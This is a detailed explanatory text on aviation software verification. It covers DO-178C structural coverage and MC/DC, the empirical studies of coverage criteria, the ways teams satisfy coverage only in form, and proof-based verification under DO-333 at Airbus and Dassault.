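DO-178B defines a decision as any true-or-false expression, wherever it appears, so the gear warning contains a decision even though it has no `if`. In ordinary software testing, a decision usually means a *branch point*, where the program chooses between two paths, as at an `if` or a loop. Under that definition, the gear warning would contain no decision, and T1 alone would satisfy even the Level A criterion.

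The two readings led to inconsistent practice, which CAST discussed in *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002), known as CAST-10. Even the people who wrote DO-178B disagreed. Some took the definition literally, some thought it was meant to cover only branch points, and others used the literal definition for MC/DC and a looser one for decision coverage. Many commercial coverage tools came from outside aviation and used the ordinary meaning.

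CAST illustrates the difference with three lines of code: `A := B or C`, then `E := A and D`, then `if E then …`. Under the literal definition, MC/DC requires tests to show that B and C each affect A, that A and D each affect E, and that E controls the branch. If only branch points count, tests only need to make E true once and false once. A programmer could then move all the logic from `if` statements into assignments, and Level A code would need no more coverage than Level B code.

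In CAST-10, a position paper rather than official policy, the authorities recommended the literal definition for both criteria. A manufacturer could still propose branch coverage in place of decision coverage, though not in place of MC/DC, and the authority would judge each case. Among other things, the manufacturer would have to derive the tests from the requirements and have standards to stop programmers from moving logic around to reduce the work. The paper's argument is persuasive because a measure of testing should not depend on whether the programmer wrote `if`.

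The literal definition does not entirely remove that dependence. CAST says that MC/DC will address the logic however a programmer distributes it, but an example in Hayhurst and colleagues shows that splitting a decision can still weaken the check. Applied to the gear warning, it looks like this:

`risky_height = height_ft < 500 or not height_valid`

`warning = risky_height and not gear_locked`

| Height reading | Gear locked? | Warning |
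|---|---|---|
| 400 ft, valid | No | On |
| 2,000 ft, invalid | Yes | Off |
| 2,000 ft, valid | No | Off |

These three tests achieve MC/DC on each line separately, but not on the single-line version, because no test shows an invalid reading turning the warning on. That is the purpose of H2, so a reviewer checking the tests against the requirements would notice that this test is missing. This is one reason to do the requirements check first and not rely on the coverage figure.

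### A line that nobody requested

Now suppose that the corrected program has two more lines:

```
warning = (height_ft < 500 or not height_valid) and not gear_locked
if test_mode:
    warning = False
```

In test mode the warning stays silent. H1 and H2 do not mention a test mode, so T1 to T5 leave test mode off, and the last line never runs. All five tests pass. At Levels A to C, the coverage report shows one unexecuted statement, and somebody has to explain it. At Level D, where nobody has to measure coverage, the line could go unnoticed.

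The way the programmer wrote the code also affects whether the gap appears. If the programmer had replaced the two extra lines with `and not test_mode` at the end of the first line, the code would behave the same way, but T1 to T5 would run every statement and produce both outcomes, so there would be no gap at Level B or C. Only MC/DC would reveal that no test had set `test_mode` to true. A coverage criterion can expose unrequested behaviour only if it counts some part of the code that exists solely for that behaviour.

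### Four explanations for a gap

NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible causes when a line of code never runs during testing: a missing test, a missing requirement, extraneous code and deactivated code. The earlier DO-178B has nearly the same list. A coverage percentage doesn't show which cause applies, and each requires different action from the team.

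If the testers overlooked a requirement for a silent test mode, the team writes the missing test from that requirement and runs it. Hayhurst and colleagues give a realistic example of a missing test, in which an aircraft with two generators should shed part of its electrical load if one fails and all of the sheddable load if both fail. Three tests cover the failure of the first generator, the second, and both. These tests achieve MC/DC if the programmer used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true, but not if the programmer wrote the equivalent "either has failed, and not both", because no test has both generators working. Both generators work in normal flight, and the requirement gives the expected result for that case, which is to shed nothing. Hayhurst and Veerhusen work through the same logic in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* and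 suggest testing all four combinations whenever a program needs an exclusive or.

Perhaps the test mode is necessary but nobody wrote a requirement for it. Mechanics have to raise and lower the gear with the aircraft on jacks, and may have asked the programmer to stop the warning from sounding while they do it. In that case the team has to write the missing requirement. It will be a derived requirement, so it also goes to the system safety assessors, who will probably ask what happens if test mode comes on in flight. The new requirement might then let test mode silence the warning only when the engines are off, and the existing code would fail a test with the engines running.

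If the line is left over from debugging, no requirement should exist for it. It is *extraneous code*, a term that DO-178C introduced. According to Pothon, the older term, dead code, covered only executable code that can never run, while extraneous code includes anything present by mistake, whether or not it can run. The team must remove it unless it remains only in the source file and does not reach the executable, for instance because the compiler drops it. In that case, the team must demonstrate that it is absent from the executable and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

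Lastly, the line may be there for another configuration, such as a ground trainer that uses the same software. Such *deactivated code* traces to a requirement but is meant not to run in the configuration that flies. DO-178C requires the team to identify it during planning, to design a mechanism that prevents it from running by accident, and to develop it as carefully as the rest. For code that is not meant to run in any configuration, the team may be able to use a lower software level or do less verification. Calling the gear warning's line "deactivated" only after it appears in a coverage report would skip the planning and leave the aircraft without protection against test mode coming on.

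NASA's handbook is more lenient than DO-178C, which requires extraneous code to be removed from the executable. The handbook says that leaving extraneous or deactivated code untested may be acceptable, and advises the project manager to make sure such code cannot run accidentally.

### Closing the gap with a copied test

An engineer can remove the gap more quickly by reading the line, turning test mode on, and writing down what the program does as the expected result. The table compares that test, C4, with one whose expected result comes from H1, which makes no exception for test mode.

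| Test | Test mode | Height reading | Gear locked? | Expected warning | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, copied from the code | On | 400 ft, valid | No | Off | Off | Pass |
| T6, from H1 | On | 400 ft, valid | No | On | Off | Fail |

Both tests run the uncovered line, so either would bring statement coverage to 100%. But C4 passes, and nobody has to ask why the line is there. The aircraft could then fly with a setting that silences the gear warning close to the ground, and with a test that would fail if anyone later corrected that behaviour. T6 fails, so the team has to change either the code or the requirement.

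The gap was useful because it showed that the requirements, the tests and the code did not match. C4 removes the evidence of that mismatch without fixing it. The coverage figure would also lose its meaning for the rest of the program, since a reader could no longer tell which lines had been compared with a requirement.

Sometimes the mismatch is an ordinary coding error. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, an output should be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer types B in place of the first A. Four requirements-based tests that would have achieved MC/DC on correct code all pass on the faulty code but leave a gap in its coverage. An engineer who goes back to the requirement for another test may try A and C true with B false. The output should be true, but the program returns false, which reveals the error. If the engineer had copied the expected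 result from the program, the test would have passed and the error would have stayed hidden.

### Connections between components

Testers can exercise every line of every component without testing how the components work together. At Levels A to C, DO-178C therefore also requires an analysis of coupling. *Data coupling* means that a component depends on data it does not fully control, as the gear warning depends on the height and validity that another component supplies. *Control coupling* means that one component influences how another runs, as a scheduler does by setting how often the gear warning is called.

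If the height component updates `height_ft` slightly before `height_valid`, the gear warning briefly combines a new number with an old flag. An engineer who sets both values by hand would never see this in a test, but it might appear when H1 and H2 are tested with the real height component running.

Pothon stresses that the analysis is meant to find out how well the requirements-based tests exercised the connections, while reviews of the design and source code check whether the coupling itself is correct. It is harder to know when this analysis is complete than when statement or decision coverage is. An FAA handbook notes that DO-178B gave no measurable criterion for it, and refers to published research on integration testing, which measures how many of the dependencies between components the tests cover. In 2017 the FAA was still publishing clarifications of the objective, in Advisory Circular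 00-69.

### Code that only the compiler wrote

A compiler can add instructions to the object code that have no counterpart in the source. For example, if the gear warning keeps its last four height readings in an array, the compiler may add a check that jumps to an error routine if the program tries to read past the end of the array. The source code has no line for that jump, so tests can cover all of the source without ever taking it. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement of a good, logic-heavy program might cover 75% or less of its object code.

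At Level A, the team must find any object code that it cannot trace directly to the source and verify that this code is correct. The extra work applies only to the untraceable code, and Hayhurst and colleagues describe the belief that MC/DC must be repeated on the object code as a common misconception. This requirement was easy to miss in DO-178B because it appeared in the text but not in the table of objectives. DO-178C lists it as an objective and, Pothon explains, extends it beyond the compiler to the linker and any other tool that helps produce the executable. A supporting discussion paper suggests that teams compile a representative set of source code patterns and study the resulting object code, which is far less work than tracing a whole program.

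Teams may also measure coverage on the object code instead of the source. Chilenski and Kurtz compared the two approaches by listing every combination in which a function could be present in or absent from the requirements, the design, the source code, the object code and the final executable. Each of the three code levels had an advantage in a few combinations, but none was better overall.

However, covering every branch in the object code does not generally achieve MC/DC. Compilers often turn a decision into a series of jumps, one per condition, and skip the remaining conditions once the outcome is certain. The three tests that covered the split version of the gear warning would take every jump both ways in the single-line version, but they would not show that an invalid reading can turn the warning on. Chilenski and Kurtz conclude that the analysis must also show that each condition independently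 affects the decision's outcome.

### What leaves no gap

Together, the requirements-based tests and the coverage analysis can reveal a mismatch in either direction, but only if there is something to mismatch.

| In the requirements? | In the code? | How it usually comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, but wrong | A requirements-based test fails |
| Yes | No | A requirements-based test fails |
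| No | Yes | The tests leave part of the code unexercised |
| No | No | It does not |

Chilenski and Kurtz list the combination in which a function is absent from everything, from the requirements to the executable, with the comment "Not an issue". The comment is right about consistency, but the same analysis assumes that the requirements may be incomplete, and an aircraft may need a function that nobody thought of.

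The gear warning has such an omission. H2 covers a failed height sensor, but neither requirement covers a failed gear sensor. If the gear sensor sticks at "locked" while the gear is up, the program gives no warning at any point in the descent. The tests come from the requirements, so none of them tries this failure, and the code has no branch for it that coverage analysis could report as untested. The team can remove the test-mode lines, achieve full MC/DC with requirements-based tests, account for every instruction in the object code, and still have a program that gives no warning when the gear sensor fails this way.

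## How well does the coverage check work, and how can it be met in form only?

By 2000, some people in the aviation industry complained that MC/DC was expensive and found few errors that ordinary tests would miss. Companies kept their test results private, so outsiders could not judge the complaint. So Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tried MC/DC on the attitude-control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite.

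### Errors that only the coverage step found

The program had about 6,000 lines of C and ten modes, which took the satellite from tumbling after release to a steady orientation. Dupuy and Leveson first ran functional tests against the specification on a simulator and found several errors, including a threshold a thousand times too high. They then measured MC/DC coverage, saw that the tests had mostly missed error-handling code, and wrote more tests to reach it.

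One of the new errors concerned the solar paddles. The software had once recorded them as 0 (folded) or 1 (deployed). Developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. The software therefore used the figures for folded paddles when the paddles were deployed. The two sets of figures were so close that the simulations looked normal, and the error was found only because the tests could not make the condition true. The same mistake blocked a switch between two modes. The specification did not mention that switch, so no functional test had exercised it.

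The extra tests also showed that a wrong magnetometer setting crashed the program, and that an error on one sun sensor made the program discard the readings from all of them. Some of the missed code, such as a check for implausible battery-bus voltages, had no requirement.

Dupuy and Leveson report that every test added to reach MC/DC exercised an important feature rather than just flipping variables. But the coverage work took about 40% of the testing time, and they did not try spending that time on more functional tests instead. They stress that this is a single case.

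There is even less evidence for preferring MC/DC to weaker criteria. Only one problem required MC/DC to detect, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle error, but only because the expression happened to contain an "or" rather than an "and".

### Tests generated to reach coverage

Dupuy and Leveson wrote their functional tests first and used coverage to see what they had missed. A tool can instead generate tests specifically to achieve coverage. One method uses a *model checker*, a program that searches the states a system can reach. An engineer enters the claim that a particular decision is never true. If the claim is false, the model checker returns a series of inputs that makes the decision true, and that series is a test.

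In *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?* (2004), Heimdahl, George and Weber used this method on a flight-guidance system from the avionics company Rockwell Collins. They made 100 faulty versions of a formal model of the system and ran tests generated for three kinds of coverage. They then gave random testing the same computing time.

| Tests | Faults found, out of 100 |
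|---|---|
| Random | 66 |
| Generated to reach every state | 32 |
| Generated to exercise every transition | 58 |
| Generated to give every decision both outcomes | 56 |

The generated tests averaged little more than one step. An aircraft has two of these guidance systems, and the inactive one copies its modes from the active one. The model checker looked for the shortest route to each target, which was usually to make the system inactive and then command it straight into the desired mode. The tests therefore reached their targets while bypassing most of the logic that chooses between modes. When Heimdahl and colleagues forced the system to stay active, the state tests found 46 faults and the transition tests 59, still fewer than the random tests found.

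The researchers studied only one system, and they measured coverage of a model, not MC/DC of code. For *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues used four Rockwell Collins systems, a NASA model of a shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 mutants of each and generated tests for several criteria, including MC/DC.

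They also tried coverage as a stopping rule. From 1,000 random tests, they kept only those that added to the coverage, and stopped when no remaining test could add more. They compared each set with purely random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median share of mutants detected by checking the program's outputs. It has two random columns because the two kinds of coverage-based set differed in size.

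| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Random, selected by MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Vertical guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Display manager 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Display manager 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Infusion manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
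| Pump alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

On the four avionics systems, the tests generated for MC/DC did worse than random tests by 6 to 19 points. On the other three, the MC/DC tests did much better than random ones, because much of the behaviour appears only after specific input sequences that random tests rarely produce. The MC/DC tests still missed more than half of the mutants in those three systems.

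Using coverage as a stopping rule helped a little on the avionics systems, by up to 5 points. It made almost no difference on the other systems, where the random tests never achieved more than about two-thirds of the possible MC/DC.

Gay and colleagues attribute the poor results on the avionics systems mainly to *masking*, in which one part of a program hides the effect of another. For example, if the gear is locked, the gear warning stays off however badly the program handles height. MC/DC requires a condition to change its own decision, but doesn't require the change to reach an output. The generated tests were short and left most inputs at zero or false, so many effects stayed hidden. When the researchers also checked every internal variable, the generated tests matched or beat the random ones on two of the four avionics systems and came within 3 points on a third.

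Observable MC/DC, a stricter criterion that requires each condition's effect to reach an output, produced tests that outperformed random tests on all seven systems. But it is harder to satisfy, and several of its inventors took part in this study.

The generated tests had one advantage in the experiment, because the researchers used a correct version of each program to generate the inputs and judge the outputs. A tool that works from faulty code has no such version. For the infusion manager, the researchers also had an early version with seven real faults, and they generated tests from it. Only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed on that version, against 27.3% of the random tests. These are percentages of tests, not faults, so they do not show how many of the seven faults each set would have found. Several of the faults were omissions, such as no handling of simultaneous requests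 to start and cancel an infusion, which coverage cannot reveal.

### A measure or a target

The meaning of these results depends on why the tests were chosen. Full coverage by tests written from the requirements is some evidence that the requirements and the code match. If a tool instead chose the inputs to exercise the code, full coverage only shows that the tool works.

Requirements coverage can also be met in form only. *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, by Staats, Whalen and colleagues, gives the example of a requirement that certain cues appear on the display when the autopilot is on. A test that leaves the autopilot off technically meets it. On the lateral guidance system, tests generated to meet each requirement in this weak sense found 17% of the mutants, while random tests of about the same size found 50%. Tests that had to show the effect of every condition in each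 requirement found 85%, slightly more than their random counterparts. A trace link from a test to H1 is similarly weak evidence if the test only confirms that the warning is off at 2,000 feet with the gear locked.

Heimdahl is an author of all three studies, and the last two use the same four Rockwell Collins systems, so they are not independent replications. Gay and colleagues cite mixed results from other researchers. Namin and Andrews found that higher coverage went with better fault detection, while Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation once they controlled for the number of tests. The finding that generated tests can do worse than random ones is solid for these systems, but the margin may well differ for others.

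### Generating tests to fill the gaps

A team with a coverage gap and a deadline can use a generator to find the missing inputs. DO-178C counts only tests that trace to requirements, but the team can add "H1" to the last column of the test table afterwards. The link may be accurate, because H1 covers every valid height. But if the expected result came from the program, a reviewer won't notice by following the link alone, but will by working out the result again from H1.

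In the FAA-sponsored study *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (2016), Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues found considerable uncertainty about how good MC/DC is as a criterion for ending testing. They recommend keeping it until something better exists, but they want reviewers to ask how a team arrived at its tests and to be suspicious of automatically generated tests until the team has explained the method.

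They also point out that engineers often notice mistakes in the requirements while writing tests by hand. Using a generator removes that chance. Nobody has measured how much this matters, but it may be a larger loss than the generated tests being weaker.

### Splitting decisions

With the gear warning split into two lines, MC/DC can miss a serious fault. Suppose the programmer types `and` for `or` in the first of the two lines:

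`risky_height = height_ft < 500 and not height_valid`

`warning = risky_height and not gear_locked`

| Height reading | Gear locked? | Required warning | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ft, invalid | No | On | On |
| 400 ft, invalid | Yes | Off | Off |
| 400 ft, valid | Yes | Off | Off |
| 2,000 ft, invalid | Yes | Off | Off |
| 2,000 ft, valid | No | Off | Off |

All five tests have correct expected results and pass, and together they achieve MC/DC on both lines. Yet the program fails to warn at a valid 400 feet with the gear up, and giving that warning is its main purpose. On a single-line version with the same mistake, any set of tests that achieved MC/DC would include one that fails. T1 would also catch the fault, so a team that starts from H1 would find it.

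In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2016), Gay, Rajan and colleagues measured the effect on the same four Rockwell Collins systems. They wrote each system in two equivalent ways, one with many simple decisions and one with fewer, more complex ones. For each version, they generated tests that achieved as much MC/DC as possible and counted the mutants those tests detected through the outputs.

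| System | Tests needed, simple | Tests needed, complex | Mutants found, simple | Mutants found, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% |
| Vertical guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| Lateral guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% |

The loss ranges from 4 to 66 points. Some of it must come from the smaller number of tests, since the researchers did not compare sets of equal size. But a certifier would see full or nearly full MC/DC for both versions. When the researchers ran the simple versions' tests on the complex versions, coverage fell to between 13% and 68%.

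The result reverses if testers check every internal variable. The tests for the simple versions then score 4 to 14 points higher, because splitting creates hundreds of intermediate values to check. Testers would have to determine an expected result for each, which Gay and colleagues consider too much work in practice.

Programmers often split decisions for good reasons, such as readability, so a reviewer cannot assume that every intermediate variable is an attempt to cheat. Some modelling tools also measured MC/DC one logic operator at a time, which gives the weak version of the check even if nobody intended it. Gay and colleagues propose keeping the readable program but having a tool recombine the decisions and measure MC/DC on the result, so that nobody has to judge the programmer's motive.

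### Requirements written from the finished code

The most thorough way to satisfy the rule in form only is to change the requirements to match the code. For example, the first faulty gear warning sounds when the height is below 500 feet *or* the gear is not locked. Somebody reads that line of code and writes a low-level requirement from it: "Set `warning` to true when `height_ft` is below 500 or `gear_locked` is false." The copied tests C1 to C3 now trace to a requirement that agrees with their expected results, so they count towards coverage. Every link in the records is valid, but r(x) has been copied from f(x), so the tests again compare the program with itself.

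A reviewer can still catch the mistake by comparing the new requirement with H1, which says "and". If the team also wrote H1 from the code, the only remaining safeguards are the system requirement and people who know how a landing gear should behave.

Working backwards in this way is called *reverse engineering*, and aviation permits it. DO-178C defines the term as "developing higher level software data from existing software data" (quoted in Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*). Teams may need it when they want to use commercial or older software whose requirements are missing or inadequate.

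The certification authorities had enough doubts about reverse engineering from source code to write a position paper on it, CAST-18. Heimdahl and colleagues list the problems it raises, including poor justification, lack of access to the original developers, and difficulties with abstraction and traceability. The gear example shows the abstraction problem, since its "requirement" only repeats the code in English. CAST-18 was never binding. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page, the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance, the group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed its links to the papers.

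Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016) treat the subject more fully in *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, also written for the FAA. They warn that misused information can conceal faults, which then remain in the software. They define reverse engineering by where the information comes from, not by the order of events, so writing low-level requirements after the code exists but without seeing it does not count. If nobody can establish whether information from the code was used, they advise assuming that some was.

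Their main safeguard is a subject matter expert, who judges whether the behaviour found in the code is acceptable. In ordinary development, the requirements supply knowledge of what is acceptable at the start, but in reverse engineering somebody has to add it deliberately. Without it, the process can only describe what the program does.

Their survey suggests that some teams lack such an expert. It went to more than 3,500 people in the industry, but only 162 answered the questions on software, so the percentages are rough. About 40% of these respondents had worked on a project that used reverse engineering, but only about 60% of the developers reported access to domain experts. Of the certifiers, 18% said they reject any project that contains reverse engineering, while developers reported that fewer than 5% of such projects were initially rejected.

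Romanski and colleagues also point to thirteen approved projects at Verocel, Romanski's own company, which does this kind of work. The approvals show that authorities accept carefully prepared reverse-engineered evidence, but not that the requirements were right.

### The safety record

If the rule worked badly, one might expect accidents in which software failed to meet its requirements. At a NASA workshop in 2013, the computer scientist John Rushby said there had been none. According to Heimdahl and colleagues, he said every commercial avionics software incident known by then came from incorrect requirements for individual components. The components met their own requirements, but together they did not do what the larger system needed. Heimdahl and colleagues themselves describe the failure rate of critical avionics software as extremely low.

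This result would be expected if requirements-based testing worked, since such testing checks the code and takes the requirements as given. But the software also went through design reviews, independent verification and configuration control, and it flew on aircraft with backup systems and trained crews. No comparable fleet flew without the coverage rule, so nobody can tell how much the rule contributed.

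A National Academies report suggested that much of the benefit of DO-178B may come from the safety culture that its strict demands create. Heimdahl and colleagues think the standard instead reflects a culture the industry already had. If either view is right, another industry could copy the coverage rule and not get the same safety record.

Rushby's remark also predates the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so the main failure fits the pattern Rushby described.

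A lesser failure may be an exception to the 2013 claim. The aircraft should have alerted the crew that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the display software did not meet the requirement for this alert, and Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the first crash. Whether it is an exception is uncertain because the mistake could have entered through a lower-level requirement or through the code.

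## What replaces structural coverage when a proof replaces the tests?

Structural coverage analysis measures how much of a program the tests have run. A proof does not run the program, so there is nothing to measure. DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some tests and substitutes four other activities for the coverage analysis.

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative to the usual means. In *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), Joyce, who belonged to the subgroup that drafted the supplement, explains that applicants had to do all the work of convincing the authorities. Airbus got credit for proofs on its A380 airliner that way, though apparently not easily.

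### What a proof leaves unchecked

MC/DC helps to judge whether tests have tried enough inputs. A proof covers every permitted input, so nobody needs to make that judgement. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper by four other members of the subgroup (Brown, Delseny and colleagues), concluded that measures such as MC/DC are not meaningful for deciding whether a formal analysis is sufficient.

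But a gap in structural coverage could mean a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. A proof makes up for only the missing test. Brown and colleagues point out that a team can prove every requirement it has and still have forgotten one.

When a proof replaces the tests, four activities in DO-333 replace structural coverage. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes them based on experience at Airbus and Dassault-Aviation.

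| Activity | What the team does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cover each requirement | Proves it, and justifies every assumption behind the proof | A false assumption makes the proof worthless |
| Show that the requirements are complete | Checks that they give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output | Cannot find a function that nobody thought of |
| Find unintended dataflow | Checks which inputs affect which outputs | Reveals a dependence, but not whether its effect is right |
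| Find extraneous code | Reviews the code, or analyses it by non-formal means | Depends on the reviewer |

Under the 2010 proposal, a team that could not show that its requirements were complete had to go back to structural coverage analysis. The subgroup thought a team could practically establish coverage of a component by proof or by tests, but not by a mixture of the two.

The proof itself must meet two more conditions. The method must be *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false, though it may raise false alarms. And if somebody has translated a requirement from English into logic, a review or analysis must confirm that the translation is faithful. Joyce worried that nobody had defined an acceptable way to show this.

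### The postcondition, case by case

For the gear warning, an engineer can write the postcondition as three cases taken from H1 and H2.

| Height reading | Required value of `warning` | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | True exactly when `gear_locked` is false | H2 |
| Valid, below 500 ft | True exactly when `gear_locked` is false | H1 |
| Valid, 500 ft or more | False | H1 |

A reading is either valid or invalid, and a valid one is either below 500 feet or not. Every input therefore falls into exactly one row, and each row gives a value for the only output. According to Moy and Ledinot, checking that the cases cover all inputs and do not overlap is enough to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition.

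The checks would catch the mistake if the last row said "above 500 ft", because a reading of exactly 500 feet would belong to no row. They would also catch it if the engineer left the word "valid" out of the last row, because an invalid reading of 2,000 would belong to two rows. With the gear up, one of those rows would require the warning to be on and the other would require it off, so no program could satisfy both.

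The completeness check can reveal a missing requirement that tests and coverage would not. Suppose nobody wrote H2 and the code ignores `height_valid`. Tests based on H1 would pass and leave no gap in the coverage. But if `height_valid` is among the function's inputs, the table has no row for an invalid reading, and a tool can report the missing row.

However, the check covers only the inputs somebody has listed. It still misses the case where the gear sensor sticks at "locked", because the function has no input for that sensor's health. Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. A reviewer who knows something about landing gear has to complete the check manually.

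A similar weakness appears in an example from DO-333 itself, a function that checks whether every cell in a zone of flash memory holds a fixed value. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* reworks the example in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language with its own proof tool. The postcondition has two cases: the function returns "OK" if every cell holds the value and "not OK" if at least one does not. These cases cover every possibility without overlap, and the tool proves the postcondition.

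But the function also returns a failure record with five fields, and the postcondition constrains only one. After a failure, the code stores details such as the faulty cell's contents in the other four, and a version that stored the wrong details would pass the same proof. Both cases mention the record, so checking that each case mentions each output would not reveal the omission. DO-333's written description of the function may specify those fields, but this proof does not check them.

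### The test-mode line again

In the coverage example, two unrequested lines set `warning` to false whenever `test_mode` was true, and only the coverage report revealed them. A proof of that program fails immediately, because the postcondition has to hold whether test mode is on or off. The program violates it on the inputs of T6 (400 feet, gear up, test mode on), so the team again has to change the code or the requirement.

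An engineer could make the proof succeed by adding a precondition that `test_mode` is false. That precondition is an assumption, and the first activity in DO-333 requires the team to justify it, in this case by showing that test mode cannot come on in flight.

The dataflow check gives a second chance to notice the unrequested code. In the design, `warning` depends on `height_ft`, `height_valid` and `gear_locked`. In SPARK, an engineer can write these dependencies as a contract, and the tool compares it with the code. It would report that `warning` also depends on `test_mode`. The check matters even more when an unrequested line leaves `warning` alone but changes a variable that another component reads, because the postcondition doesn't cover that variable and would still hold.

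None of this helps if someone copies the test-mode exception from the code into both the postcondition and the design. The proof would then succeed, and only the review against H1 could catch the mistake.

### Why people look for extraneous code

Now suppose the program has a different extra line:

```
if height_valid and height_ft < 0:
    warning = False
```

The precondition limits a valid height to between 0 and 2,500 feet, so the assignment can never run. The proof passes because the postcondition holds, and the dataflow check passes because `warning` depends on the same three inputs as before. Coverage analysis would have shown the assignment as unexecuted. The line is harmless for now, but if the aircraft later gets a height sensor that can read slightly below zero, the precondition will no longer be true and the line could silence a warning near the ground.

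A tool could easily find this particular line. But to find every such line in every program, it would have to determine whether any input can reach each part of the code, and computability theory shows that no algorithm can do this for all programs. According to Moy and Ledinot, a practical tool will therefore either miss some extraneous code or raise so many false alarms that it is useless. A tool that misses some and reports that there is none would be unsound, and so unacceptable. DO-333 therefore calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)".

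The rule stops a team from presenting an incomplete search as a proof, but it does not make the search more reliable, because human reviewers miss things too. The reviewer also has less to find than in ordinary testing. AdaCore explains that if the requirements are complete and specify every output and its dependencies, any extraneous code should be dead and have no unintended effect.

Joyce was less confident in 2011. Formal methods were not commonly used to detect unintended functions, and some members of the subgroup could not see how to use them this way with the tools they had. Without a real substitute for coverage analysis, a team might have to do almost as much testing as before.

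### Unit proof at Airbus

For part of its software, Airbus replaces the unit testing of individual C functions with *unit proof*. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that the company has used this method industrially since 2002. By 2013, unit proof had replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

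The work follows a fixed order. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as preconditions, postconditions and constraints on dataflow. An engineer then writes the C code. The proof tool receives the requirements and the code only after both are written. The tool extracts the data and control flows from the code, an engineer compares them with the design, and the tool tries to prove that each function meets its requirements.

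Writing the specification before the code prevents anyone from copying it from the code, which is the most direct way of breaking the avionics rule. It does not provide independence, since the same engineer may write both the requirement and the code. It also helps less when a low-level requirement is already nearly code. At Airbus, informal low-level requirements were typically written in pseudo-code, according to *Formalise to automate* by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues.

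Moy and Ledinot describe how Airbus carries out the four activities:

- Engineers prove each property for all inputs and verify every assumption behind the proof.
- The tool checks that the formal contract specifies some behaviour for all possible inputs. Engineers then check by hand that it gives the value of each output under each condition.
- The dataflow comparison confirms that the code uses the data that the design says it should.
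- An independent reviewer reads the source code to look for unreachable code.

The high-level requirements stayed informal, so Airbus still tested the integrated software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. Even so, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. The article gives no figures for the saving, and employees of Airbus and of AdaCore, which sells proof tools, helped write it.

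By 2018, Airbus was extending the method to all new avionics software projects. Brahmi and colleagues say that verification accounts for about 70% of development costs and that the goal is to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In the new process, engineers write low-level requirements in a formal language, and a compiler turns them into either proof contracts or test contracts. Each function is then either proved or tested to the structural coverage its level requires. This fits the subgroup's view that a component should have one kind of coverage or the other.

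The expected results for the tests come from the same formal requirements, so testers only have to choose the inputs. The proof tool also checks that the requirements cover every starting state of a function, even when the team will test the function instead of proving it. This is useful because a case missing from the requirements weakens tests as much as proofs.

Airbus also intended the language for moving older software into the new process. In that case the code comes first, so the order of steps no longer prevents anyone from copying a requirement from the code.

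### Robustness at Dassault

Dassault-Aviation applied proof to a different problem, whether abnormal inputs could ever make an *assertion* false in the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Assertions are statements that must stay true for the program to work properly. The software contains a few hundred, and most require a number to stay within a certain range.

From 2004, a group at the company experimented with using proof to answer it. A tool generates the C code from a graphical model, and the units the group analysed average roughly 50,000 lines. The group proved about 85% of the assertions by *abstract interpretation*, which tracks ranges of values through a program instead of single values. For example, if a height lies between 0 and 2,500 feet, half of it must lie between 0 and 1,250. The remaining assertions needed deductive proof, the kind Airbus uses.

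To cover abnormal inputs, the engineers widened the input ranges. A peer review of the assertions served as the completeness check, and a qualified code generator ensured that the C code had no dataflow absent from the model. Moy and Ledinot do not describe a search for extraneous code at Dassault.

*Software is infrastructure* says that the Dassault team replaced integration robustness testing with proof. Moy and Ledinot describe it similarly but explain that Dassault had never done this part of the work by testing. Control engineers had argued by hand that the assertions would hold, which took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the proof also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved no time on the first release and roughly a month on each later one. Dassault's experience is therefore good evidence that proof can replace repeated manual analysis of a large program, but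 weaker evidence that it can replace tests.

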